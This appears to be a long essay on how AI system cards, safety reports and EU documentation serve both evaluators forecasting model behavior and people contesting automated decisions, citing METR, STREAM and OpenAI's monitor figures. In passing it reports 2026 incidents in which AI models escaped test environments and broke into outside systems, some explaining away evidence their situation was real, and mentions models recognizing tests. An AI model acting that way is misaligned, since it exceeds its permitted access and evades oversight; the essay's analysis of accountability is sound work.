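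Much of the disagreement concerned whether AI had doubled the pace of Anthropic's research. In its public report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

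METR seems right about the wording. Suppose the estimate of 1.97 had a standard error of 0.2, which would be very precise for something as hard to measure as the speed of research. If the errors follow a bell curve, there would be a 44% chance that the true factor was above two. Anthropic had reasons to think its estimate was too high, so its own probability may have been lower, but a reader of the public report would not have guessed that the question was close. The public statement may have been true, but Anthropic made it much less informative by leaving out the uncertainty, and only someone who had read both versions could have noticed.

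However, other readers can't check most of METR's reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published the same day, is a broader study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

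If the evidence reveals how to make AI research faster, publishing it might help competitors build dangerous models sooner, so this reason for redacting it deserves some weight. But Anthropic would also lose a commercial advantage by publishing it, and someone who sees only the redacted version can't tell which concern was behind any particular cut.

METR had partly addressed this problem by negotiating the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether METR's findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. But METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very uncertain about it. A second reviewer would be most useful for this kind of evidence, and outsiders can't review it without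 Anthropic's permission.

On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on observations of current models. So the company did not concede METR's point about its July models, though its public position on the threshold changed within a week of the review.

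### The STREAM reporting standard

Most critics will never get METR's level of access, so they depend on how much a developer puts in its public report. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, propose a standard for this, which they developed with 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. STREAM covers benchmark tests of whether a model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Its 28 criteria fall into six groups:

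- Relevance to the threat: which danger the test relates to, which scores would rule it in or out, and a sample question.
- Construction and grading: how many questions there are, and who or what marks the answers.
- Elicitation: which version of the model the developer tested, with which safeguards, and how hard it tried to get the model's best performance.
- Results: scores, uncertainty and the effect of different test conditions.
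- Baseline: how human experts do on the same questions, or another comparison if there is a good reason not to use people.
- Interpretation: what the developer concludes, what would have changed its mind, how long it had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreements about them.

The standard grades only how developers report their tests, so a developer could get full marks for clearly describing a bad test. When details would help someone build a weapon, McCaslin and colleagues recommend that the developer show them to an independent body and include that body's statement in the report. METR's table of redacted evidence serves a similar purpose.

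*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied the criteria to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper counted 23 criteria in total because some are alternatives to each other. At least one report partly met 16 of these, and at least one fully met 8. The best-documented single test in the o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 criteria that applied to it, the best in the Claude report 11 of 23, and the best in the Gemini report 5 of 19.

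The missing details could change a reader's conclusion. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59% on a test of solving problems in virology laboratories, using an easier version in which the model picks a single correct answer. When the test's makers later ran the version they recommend, in which the model has to find every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A critic who saw only the first pair of scores would have no reason to think o3 more dangerous than o1. OpenAI was not necessarily careless, because the test's makers had not yet published their recommended method when it wrote its report.

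Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores, the model scored higher than the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the others. One of the human scores came from a harder version of the test, so that comparison somewhat favors the model. Even so, performing about as well as an expert suggests a very different level of risk from outperforming an earlier model.

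No report met the remaining seven criteria. None included a sample question or a full account of how the developer had tried to elicit its model's best performance, and none specified which results would have changed the company's conclusion.

Reed and colleagues had all helped write the standard they used to grade the reports. They graded only three, chosen partly because they were unusually detailed. They sent their judgments to the companies for comment before finalizing them, which should have caught plain mistakes. The reports predate the standard and are now well over a year old. The GPT-5.3-Codex card from February 2026 includes some of the information listed in STREAM. For one biology test, for example, OpenAI gives the number of questions (108), the number of scientists who set the human baseline (19) and their median score (42%).

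OpenAI also came closer to explaining what would change its mind about cybersecurity. It used three hacking tests, and earlier models had missed its threshold on at least one. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, so OpenAI could no longer rule out High capability. OpenAI had no equivalent threshold for long-range autonomy, which is a large part of why nobody could settle its dispute with the Midas Project.

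### What an outsider needs to dispute a safety claim

A critic first needs a claim that could turn out to be wrong. METR could dispute "not yet by a factor of 2" because it contains a number. In the GPT-5.3-Codex card, OpenAI wrote that its monitoring of internal use suggested the model had "a low propensity for misalignment". To dispute this, a critic would need to know how many sessions the monitor read, how many it flagged, how often it misses bad behavior, and what rate OpenAI would no longer call low. OpenAI gave none of these figures with the claim.

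A safety report with the right figures can help even a person contesting a single decision. OpenAI uses an automated monitor to look for dangerous hacking requests, and users it flags can lose access to some features or, in serious cases, their accounts. The same card includes results from a deliberately difficult test of this monitor, which OpenAI filled with borderline cases and past failures. When the monitor judged the model's responses, it caught 88.8% of the dangerous ones, but only 24.1% of its flags were correct. A security researcher whose account OpenAI had restricted could cite the second figure to ask for a human review, though it would not prove the flag wrong, and the share of correct flags in ordinary use may be quite different. OpenAI published the figure to show how well it protects the public, but it is close to the kind of figure the benefit claimant needs about her fraud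 flag.

A critic only has to show that a safety report fails to support its conclusion, not that the model is dangerous. In its May review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but still showed that Anthropic had not supported that conclusion. This standard is much easier to meet, and it is fair when the developer holds nearly all the evidence. To demonstrate the danger themselves, outsiders would need the model, the test data and often the private conversations of millions of users.

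People who challenge a safety report need some way to find out what the developer left out. STREAM helps because a reader can use its checklist to notice, for instance, that a report has no human baseline. But a reader can't learn from the checklist that the developer expressed less confidence in a private draft than in the published one, or that a model broke out of a test environment last month. Somebody has to see the internal records and be free to report that they differ from the public version. METR had that freedom only in part, and only because Anthropic agreed to it.

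A critic also needs someone with the power to act. The Raines have a court that can order OpenAI to produce documents and pay damages. The Midas Project relies on an Attorney General who may or may not be investigating. METR can publish its disagreement, but it can't make Anthropic revise the report. People who object to a forecast before anyone has been hurt are in the weakest position, because courts mostly deal with harm that has already happened. If a developer's published rules are specific enough, these critics can at least accuse it of breaking them under SB 53.

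## Whether one document can serve both purposes

A few published figures, such as the share of a monitor's flags that are correct, help both an evaluator and a person with a complaint. Most figures help only one of them, because the two need different information.

| | The claimant disputing a refusal | The evaluator forecasting behavior |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | One decision and the record behind it | A rate across many conversations |
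| Readers | The claimant, her lawyer, a hearing officer | The developer's managers, outside testers, a regulator |
| Timing | After the decision and before the appeal deadline, perhaps years after release | Before release, with a check some weeks later |
| Detail | Her data, the rule, the reasons, the software version | Definitions, sampling, grading errors, uncertainty |
| Power to compel an answer | Someone who can order disclosure and reverse the decision | Someone who can demand test results and delay the release |

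The contrast is weaker when people challenge a whole system, as the Idaho plaintiffs did largely with evidence about many people's budgets.

One practical problem is that an evaluator mostly cares about the next model, but the claimant needs the document for the version that flagged her. Developers that sign the European Union's voluntary *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) promise to keep earlier versions of their documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market.

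Neither reader can do much with the documentation if the developer can ignore their questions. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta for disclosing break-ins by their models, but points out that nobody outside the companies could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened.

Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, run its own evaluations and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs' Safety Claims*). The Commission can fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). The Office sent its first formal requests on August 24 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for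 information*).

OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered documents about the summer's break-ins, but the Office judged them insufficient and sent both companies requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Constantin (2026) reports in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers dispute how far the AI Act reaches. The claimant has no power over the vendor comparable to the Office's.

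### An accurate forecast that gives nobody grounds for complaint

Suppose an evaluator predicts that a new chatbot will claim to have read a source it never opened in 20 of every 100,000 turns, where a turn is one user message and the model's reply. After release, the developer checks 100,000 turns and finds 20 such failures. Of those turns, 1,000 are from people writing in Somali, and they contain 5 of the 20 failures.

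| | Turns | Failures | Rate per 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Somali | 1,000 | 5 | 500 |
| All other languages | 99,000 | 15 | 15 |
| Everyone | 100,000 | 20 | 20 |

The forecast was exactly right, yet people writing in Somali met the failure at 25 times the average rate. This is very unlikely to be chance, because at the average rate the probability of five or more failures in 1,000 turns is about two in a million. Someone who missed an appeal deadline because the chatbot misreported the rules would learn from the system card only that such failures are very rare and that the developer predicted them correctly. If anything, the forecast would help the developer's lawyers defend against that person's complaint.

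Disaggregated evaluation would expose the problem only if the developer tested enough turns in Somali. A simulation of 10,000 turns would include about 100 in Somali, and there is a 61% chance that none of those would contain the failure. Developers can identify a user's language from the text, but they usually don't know a user's race, disability or income, so they would have to collect sensitive data to count failures for those groups.

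The average can also improve while the group does worse. If the next model fails 15 times per 100,000 turns and 10 of those failures are in Somali, the overall failure rate has dropped by a quarter but the group's rate has doubled.

Even the group's failure rate would not show whether one person's complaint is correct, since 99.5% of the turns in Somali did not have the failure. To support her complaint, she needs the record of her conversation.

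Conversely, a complete record of one wrong decision can be enough to contest it but of little use for prediction. Suppose the benefit agency kept everything about the claimant's refusal: the details it held, the fraud score of 0.83, the threshold of 0.8, the software version, the name of the official who signed the letter, and the duplicate payslip that had doubled her recorded earnings. She wins her appeal within a week. An evaluator who reads this file learns only that the failure rate is above zero. The rate could be one in ten or one in a million, because the file does not show how many honest claims the software handled correctly. The file also contains nothing about the model the vendor will train next year.

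The evaluator may still find in the file a kind of failure that nobody had named, which she can then define and count. She could also run the same claim through the next model, but a pass would show little about other claims, particularly if the vendor had trained the model on this one.

### Whether liability makes developers less frank

If a developer forecasts in writing that its model will fail 20 times per 100,000 turns, a plaintiff could cite the forecast as evidence that the developer knew of the danger. If the actual rate turns out to be 40, the plaintiff could also cite the forecast as evidence of carelessness. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise publishing less. Gebru and colleagues dropped questions about legal compliance from the datasheet on lawyers' advice, and some of the people Kawakami and colleagues interviewed expected companies to avoid written records of harm.

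Nobody appears to have measured whether lawsuits change what developers forecast. A practitioner's blog post, tianpan.co's *the model card your procurement team treated like a datasheet* (2026), describes a related problem with contracts. In its example, a customer's contract cites a 92% score from a model card published in March. By December the developer has retrained the model twice and can no longer reproduce the score, but the customer's auditor asks for evidence of it. The example is an illustration rather than a documented case, so it is weak evidence. The post recommends writing a separate document for the contract.

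OpenAI's conduct counts against the strongest version of the worry, that liability will stop companies from publishing forecasts. The company began putting forecasts from its deployment simulations in system cards after the Raines had sued it, including one that predicted a rise in disallowed sexual content. But those forecasts are averages across all users, so they are of little use to an individual plaintiff. Liability may be more likely to keep known weaknesses and rates for particular groups of users out of public cards than to stop forecasts altogether.

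The law could protect developers who make honest mistakes in predicting a model's behavior. Under American securities law, investors generally can't sue a company over a financial forecast that turned out wrong if the company labeled it as a forecast and gave meaningful warnings. A comparable rule for AI would stop a plaintiff from treating a missed forecast as proof of negligence, but the developer would remain liable for the harm itself. The rule should not cover a developer that correctly predicted a serious harm and released the model anyway, since a court ought to see that forecast. The EU relies more on confidential reports to a regulator, which probably encourages developers to be frank but hides the reports from the people affected.

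### Whether publishing tests spoils them

A test stops measuring what it should once a model has trained on it, and developers train models on much of the public internet. Keeping the exact questions out of the training data may not be enough. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios similar to a test can improve the score without improving behavior elsewhere.

Secrecy also has drawbacks. *Safety First! Modelling Requirements from GPT-5 System Card using Lightweight Safety Models* (Khuu, Lacroix and colleagues, 2026) notes that much of the sensitive test content and the code for running the tests remains confidential. Companies often justify this secrecy as a way to prevent misuse, but it reminds Khuu and colleagues of Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which the company built software to cheat on the official test.

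The comparison suggests that secrecy protects a test only if someone other than the developer holds the questions. Volkswagen could cheat because it knew what the test involved. A developer that writes its own tests and shows them to nobody has the same advantage, and outsiders can't check its results.

*2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) argues for far more openness, with evaluation data released question by question and in as much detail as possible. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) argues that fixed tests have problems even when nobody leaks them.

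Developers can avoid much of this conflict by publishing some parts of a test and holding back others. A developer can publish the test's method, the number of questions and a random sample of them, then release the rest after replacing the test. Under the EU code's Safety and Security chapter, signatories give the AI Office at least five random inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more on request. They also promise not to train models on independent outside evaluators' test runs without permission.

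Evaluators can also use hidden questions to check forecasts. AIMS's *The Predictive AI Evaluation Challenge is open* (2026) announced a contest in which entrants submit code that predicts how models will respond to questions the entrants can't see.

Simulations built from recent conversations are harder to contaminate, because the developer can draw a new sample for each release. The fraud software learns only from data that the vendor supplies, so publishing test claims need not contaminate it. But publishing them might show fraudsters which details to avoid.

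### Reports too long for the people they concern

OpenAI's model cards for GPT-2 and GPT-3 each filled one page. GPT-5's system card is about 60 pages long, and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4.6 is more than 200, according to Khuu and colleagues. They identified the claims in the GPT-5 card using two annotators and a third expert, whose meetings alone took about ten hours over three weeks. They found 74 claims and inferred 22 requirements that the claims seemed intended to meet.

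Someone worried about unequal treatment would have learned little from the reading. Of the 74 claims, 29 concern chemical and biological capabilities. Only one claim supports the requirement that GPT-5 be fair, and it reports one benchmark result. OpenAI does not define fairness in the card.

Short documents can be hard to use too. *Interactive Model Cards* (2022) concluded from user studies that, without careful design, model cards are inaccessible to many people who use AI models in their work. Interactive features helped participants understand a model's behavior, but the study still found the material on unintended uses, ethics and safety too ambiguous to act on.

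*"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) discusses certification labels as an alternative for people without technical expertise. A label could show the claimant that someone had approved the fraud software, but it would give her no information she could use to contest a decision.

The usual response to the problem of length is to write separately for different readers. In *The CLeAR Documentation Framework for AI Transparency*, Chmielinski, Newman and colleagues propose that documentation should be comparable across systems, legible to its intended readers, actionable (useful for what those readers have to do) and robust (kept up to date). They acknowledge that these principles conflict. For example, standard fields make two products easier to compare but leave less room for what is particular to each. The researchers suggest either separate versions or one document in layers,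 with summaries for non-technical readers and full technical detail for everyone else.

Layered documentation would help people who write in Somali only if the summary included their rate. A writer condensing 200 pages will be tempted to keep the figure of 20 per 100,000 and drop the 500. Separate versions can also diverge, as Anthropic's private and public accounts of its research speed-up did. The CLeAR principles do not determine which facts a summary has to keep. Chmielinski and colleagues list recourse as a benefit of documentation, but they call documentation "necessary but not sufficient" for accountability. They present the framework as guidance drawn from experience, not as a method they have tested on affected people.

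A claimant can now ask an AI assistant to search 200 pages for her, which weakens the objection to length, but the assistant can't find a group rate that the developer never published.

### Public evaluations that anyone can challenge

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, wants to make measuring model behavior a shared public activity. Researchers would build a simulated setting, such as a chatbot's conversation with a vulnerable user, run several models through it, and have an AI judge count how often a defined behavior occurs. The data would be open, so other people could point out flaws in the test, notice behaviors the researchers had missed, and contribute better settings or judging instructions.

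Under this proposal, a critic of a test can add to it. An organization for Somali speakers could add several thousand prompts in Somali, measure the failure rate and publish it beside the overall rate. A forecaster could use the same result to improve the next prediction. Transluce also wants methods to stay consistent enough to compare models over time, which would avoid the problem with OpenAI's harassment figures in two successive system cards.

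However, the proposal lets people challenge evaluations, not decisions. It does not require developers to respond, fix a product or compensate a user. Outsiders would still lack the recent private conversations they need to predict real use from a test result.

*Community Evals* describes a similar but smaller system that Hugging Face has built. Any user can submit test results for a model, and the site displays them as community results without waiting for the model's authors to approve them. But the authors can close a submission and hide its results, so the people being criticized have some control over whether readers see the criticism.

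Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues (2025) propose a stronger arrangement in *EvalCards*, which draws on a review of 68 papers about evaluation reporting. Every report would link to a form for disputing its claims and name the team responsible for replying. The developer would publish its review criteria and response deadlines, and confirmed complaints would lead to corrections or further tests. Their format also has a place for outside risk assessments, but they had none to enter for at least two of the three models they tried it on.

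### Safety arguments in place of cards

Developers could also replace the card with a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965. Anthropic and Google DeepMind now include safety cases in their safety frameworks.

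Khuu and colleagues redrew parts of the GPT-5 card as diagrams in which evidence supports a strategy and the strategy supports a conclusion. The fairness diagram has only three boxes: a benchmark result, the strategy of testing for bias, and the conclusion that GPT-5 is fair. The diagram for chemical and biological capabilities is much larger. It shows that the chemistry argument relies on safeguards and one threshold assessment, whereas the biology argument relies on safeguards and three additional strategies. This imbalance is easy to miss in OpenAI's text, which discusses the two together. Safeguards account for half of all the evidence.

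A critic can use such a diagram to challenge one link and show which conclusions depend on it. A forecaster can use it to see which assumptions might not hold for a new model. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes a card for "defeaters", which are reasons to doubt a safety argument.

A developer may write the argument only after it has decided to release the model. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for frontier AI mostly justify deploying a finished model because tests found no problem. In aerospace, they argue, an engine is safe because of engineering decisions made throughout its development, not because planes don't crash in tests. A safety case that leaves out such decisions can become "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision already made. They see a similar worry in some AI safety researchers' objection that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects"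 and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. They propose starting the safety case when development begins and maintaining it until the system is retired, so that writing it becomes a way of collecting evidence.

The method may also suit frontier models less well than engines. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) points out that traditional safety cases rely on clear system boundaries, stable designs and known failure modes, which generative AI lacks. The paper offers reusable templates for AI, but a template can't include failure modes that nobody has thought of.

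Whether a safety case helps the claimant depends on its main conclusion. An argument that a model will not help anyone build a weapon contains nothing about unemployment benefit. But if the benefit agency had to defend the claim that its software wrongly flags no more than 3% of honest claimants in any group, the 12% rate for group B in the earlier example would refute that claim.

### Europe's two documents

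The EU code of practice calls for two separate documents. The European Commission accepts the code as a way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories document each general-purpose model, with an exception for some open-source ones. They also write a safety report for models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones.

Signatories can use the *Model Documentation Form* for the basic documentation. It has columns for the AI Office, national authorities and "downstream providers", the companies that build products on the model. It has no column for people affected by those products and no field for test results. Methods for detecting bias in the training data go to the authorities on request but not to downstream providers. A vendor that rebuilt its fraud software on such a model could ask for further information it needs, and the developer would normally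 have 14 days to answer. The code encourages signatories to consider publishing the form but doesn't require them to.

The safety report, called a Model Report, comes closer to what an evaluator needs. Under the Safety and Security chapter, developers explain why they consider the risks acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. They update the report if one of these occurs. They also include all evaluation results relevant to those risks and describe how they ran the tests.

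The AI Office receives the Model Report without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. The public gets a summary only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

Incident reports document harm to particular people. Developers have 10 days to report a death after learning that their model was involved, and 15 days to report serious harm to someone's health or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. They identify the victim or affected group, describe the chain of events, and later add an analysis of the cause, including the model's outputs. These reports connect an individual harm to evidence about the model better than either of the main documents does. But they go to the authorities, and the chapter does not require developers to give the victim a copy.

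Martino Lena argues that the AI Office still can't see the choices behind developers' technical results, such as what they count as safe, which evaluations they treat as conclusive and when they stop testing. Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make these choices visible without dictating them. The complaint seems overstated for companies that signed the code, since they have to explain how they decided to proceed and record key decisions for the Office. It is more convincing for the public, which sees a summary at most.

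### Fields for a joint document

Different readers need different versions, but all should come from one set of facts. Existing proposals cover several of the necessary fields. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* calls for developers to report how closely their models follow their published rules of behavior. Sidhpurwala and colleagues would add a log of safety hazards that people have reported and developers have fixed. Dhar and colleagues would link each outside assessment to the version it tested.

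| Field | Use in a forecast | Use in a challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Model version, dates and earlier editions | Ties the prediction to one model | Identifies the version that made the decision |
| Intended behavior, excluded uses, and how often the model follows the rules | Defines what to count | Provides a standard for judging the developer or operator |
| Predicted rate, uncertainty, grading errors and the later result | Lets others score the forecast | Shows what the developer expected, and when |
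| Failures and totals for each group and setting | Allows a new estimate when the mix of users changes | Reveals a group that fares much worse than average |
| Test conditions, sample outputs, and who holds the hidden questions | Helps readers judge whether the results carry over | Helps an expert find flaws |
| Conditions under which the safety argument fails | Shows when the forecast needs revising | Gives a critic a specific event to cite |
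| Outside assessments of the same version | Checks the developer's estimate | Supplies evidence the developer did not write |
| Log of hazards, incidents and fixes | Suggests behaviors to track | Shows whether others had the same problem |
| How to dispute a claim, who must answer, by when, and who can overrule them | Corrects errors before the next forecast | Leads to someone with the power to act |

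The claimant's own file has to stay separate for privacy reasons, so the joint document should explain how to get it, including what the operator keeps about each decision, for how long, and whom to ask. The person who missed her appeal deadline could then combine the published figure of 5 failures in 1,000 Somali turns with a copy of the conversation that misled her.

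## Do the two traditions disagree about facts or about purpose?

Two people could agree on every field in a joint document and still want it for different reasons. Whether they then disagree depends on what disagreement is, a question central to the American philosopher C. L. Stevenson's (1908–1979) work on ethics. On his account, people disagree in belief when their beliefs can't all be true, and in attitude when their wishes, plans or preferences can't all be satisfied. In both cases, at least one of them must also want to remove the conflict, so two friends who prefer different restaurants disagree only if they want to eat together.

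The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* illustrates the difference with medical researchers. Two researchers who both want to cure a disease may disagree about whether a treatment works, and a trial could settle that. But a trial would not settle a dispute between two researchers who agree that each of two treatments would cure a different disease and disagree about which one should get the limited money.

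Most real disputes involve both beliefs and attitudes. A union and a company may disagree about whether to raise wages and about how much the cost of living has risen. Beliefs and attitudes also influence each other. Stevenson thought attitudes determine which facts matter in such a dispute, because a fact is relevant only if it might change what somebody wants. The dispute ends when the two sides' attitudes agree, even if some of the facts are still unsettled. Philosophers have objected to Stevenson's larger theory, on which moral judgments consist at least partly of attitudes, but his distinction between beliefs and attitudes is useful without it.

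His definition also sets a stricter test for whether the claimant's lawyer and the evaluator disagree. They may agree on every fact and still ask for different documents, but they disagree only if nobody can supply both or someone has to decide which comes first.

### How capable AI is

The largest factual disagreement is about what AI can do. In the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) denies that the term refers to a coherent set of technologies. Companies put chess programs, translation software and protein models under one label, which in Bender's view creates the illusion of a single thing that learns flexibly. Bender also argues that claims about a language model's "capabilities" extrapolate from finite sets of test questions, and are unsupported without a theory of how the system gets its answers right.

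The warning about test questions is sound, and everyone who forecasts model behavior has to deal with the same problem. But the description of separate, purpose-built systems does not fit current language models well, since a single model can translate, write programs and break into computer networks. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the break-in showed that they could hack, and it made no difference to Hugging Face whether "reasoning" was the right word for what they did.

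In 2022, Raji and colleagues called fears of losing control of AI "extremely premature" and wrote that nobody seriously disputed that such a loss of control was far off. Their reason was that anyone who fears AI will work too well has to assume that it works at all, and they had just collected hundreds of cases in which it had not. They still called worries of this general kind legitimate, but complained that people who worried about powerful language models neglected more mundane hazards.

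Later progress has made the claim about timing out of date. The 2026 break-ins were limited losses of control. That year the chief scientists and cofounders of several leading AI companies signed a statement, reprinted in Jack Clark's newsletter, warning of a "real risk" that AI development will outpace people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. The signatories build this technology, so a skeptic could call the warning another boast. The break-ins are better evidence, because Hugging Face counted the attackers' actions itself.

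The argument also had a weak step from the start. Raji and colleagues wrote that the fear of badly chosen objectives presumes an industry that can make AI carry out any clearly stated goal, but only some versions of that fear do. A system can also be dangerous because it is very good at some things and unreliable at others. The incidents in which Claude models got into outside companies' systems were both losses of control and functionality failures, because the models had the skill to break in but judged their situation so poorly that they explained away the evidence that it was real.

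Raji and colleagues' account of products failing in use has held up well. Workado was still overselling its AI detector in 2025, and police were still searching with blurred photographs in 2026. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor offer one explanation in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), arguing that AI methods can improve quickly while applications and adoption take decades. In earlier research, they had listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people based on predictions of their future, such as whether they will commit a crime. Most of these used decades-old statistical methods with a small set of hand-picked inputs.

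Someone refused a benefit today may well be dealing with software like that, while the evaluator tests a model that can work on a hard problem for hours. The two sides therefore disagree less about capability once each says which systems it means.

### How likely severe novel behavior is

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI acts against its makers' or users' intentions with disastrous results, a "speculative" risk. They mean that the true risk may be zero and that research could help to show whether it is. They compare it to the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. Whether the asteroid would hit was already determined, and further measurements resolved the uncertainty. A 10% estimate for nuclear war is different because it mostly reflects events that have not happened yet.

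They doubt this mainly because organizations extend trust in steps. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owners would shut it down long before letting it run anything important. They regard deception during testing as an engineering problem and expect better AI to help detect it.

The events of 2026 fit this argument only in part, and they don't establish how likely a catastrophe is. The models that broke into outside systems got in by escaping from a test, or because someone had misconfigured the test, rather than by earning access in steps. A model that recognizes tests might also pass the early steps without showing how it would behave later. But Narayanan and Kapoor think the best protection against a misaligned model is ordinary security outside the model, and that is what stopped the attack on Hugging Face.

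Experts differ widely on the question. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with experience in machine learning. The table gives their average agreement with four statements, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree).

| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
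| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation drives will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups gave similar answers on whether AIs will develop a drive to preserve themselves, but differed much more on whether people could still switch those AIs off. Judging by the averages, most respondents in every group, including many who thought others exaggerate catastrophic risks, also wanted researchers to take those risks seriously.

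The sample is weak. Only about 10% of the people Field contacted replied, and every average for safety researchers is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that only seven answered. Most of the safety researchers came from a single fellowship program. Most of the academics had written machine-learning papers, so the survey does not compare the safety tradition with people who support benefit claimants.

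Field's survey does show how closely beliefs and attitudes can go together. Respondents who wanted artificial general intelligence soon, which Field defined as AI better at science than the best human scientists, averaged 3.4 on the statement about turning AIs off. Those who never wanted it built averaged 1.8. A survey taken at one point in time can't show whether people want the technology soon because they trust that AIs can be turned off, or the reverse.

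The same problem affects Field's finding that the least worried respondents knew least about safety research. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AIs with very different goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as staying switched on. Field recommends explaining such concepts better. That may help, but people who are already worried also have more reason to read about them.

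### Whether tests predict behavior, and whether developers report honestly

The two traditions agree more about the value of tests than their reputations suggest. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) examined 163 papers that dealt with both AI ethics and AI safety in some depth. About three quarters of the papers from each field discussed what evidence a safety claim needs. One paper from each field questions whether tests measure what their makers say they measure. The ethics paper criticizes many benchmarks for not clearly defining what they measure, and the safety paper warns that a tool meant to detect truthfulness inside a model may only be detecting whether a sentence contains a negation.

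The forecasting results are consistent with either view. OpenAI's simulation predicted most rates closely but was far off on the one recently discovered behavior. Better data could change minds on both sides, so any disagreement here is about facts.

Disagreement about what counts as good data is harder to settle. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and interviewed 17. Researchers from all backgrounds thought studies with human participants were valuable, and several technical researchers criticized their own field's habit of reducing a complicated harm to one score. But technical researchers as a group valued human studies less and worked across disciplines less often. If one person trusts interviews with 20 wrongly accused claimants and another trusts only an error rate, a new study of either kind will persuade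 only one of them. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly through a conference that brings both fields together, so they may have found more agreement than exists elsewhere.

Writers in both traditions distrust developers, but they suspect different things. Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo (2026), in *Competing visions of ethical AI*, counted words in OpenAI's public writing from December 2015 to July 2025. Of 424 articles on its website, 16 contained "ethics" or a related word. Use of "ethics" peaked in 2024, when it appeared seven times, while "safe" and "safety" appeared 687 times. Of 52 research articles that OpenAI had tagged "ethics and safety", only seven used a form of "ethics" in the text.

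Wilfley and colleagues discuss these results in terms of "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language to improve a reputation. Word counts can't establish ethics-washing, because a company can test for discrimination without calling it ethics, or talk about ethics constantly and do nothing. The counts do show whose vocabulary OpenAI adopted, which helps explain why people in the accountability tradition feel that its reports are written for someone else.

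People concerned with safety have their own complaints, such as the Midas Project's about OpenAI and METR's about Anthropic. A critic of benefit software would probably agree with both.

### To whom, for whom and by whom

Other disputes would remain even if the two traditions agreed about the facts, such as who is owed an explanation. Raji and colleagues point out that explanations serve several purposes: an engineer wants to find a bug, a regulator wants to check a company, a consumer wants to do better next time, and a person who was refused something wants grounds to object. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found this difference in the literature. Ethics researchers study cases where people subject to automated decisions get no explanation or one they can't use, while safety researchers study a model's internals to monitor and control it. Concern about a lack of recourse appears almost only in ethics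 papers.

An account of the fraud model's internals could fully satisfy the evaluator without giving the claimant a reason she could cite in an appeal letter. No fact about the model determines whether the vendor should serve the evaluator or the claimant.

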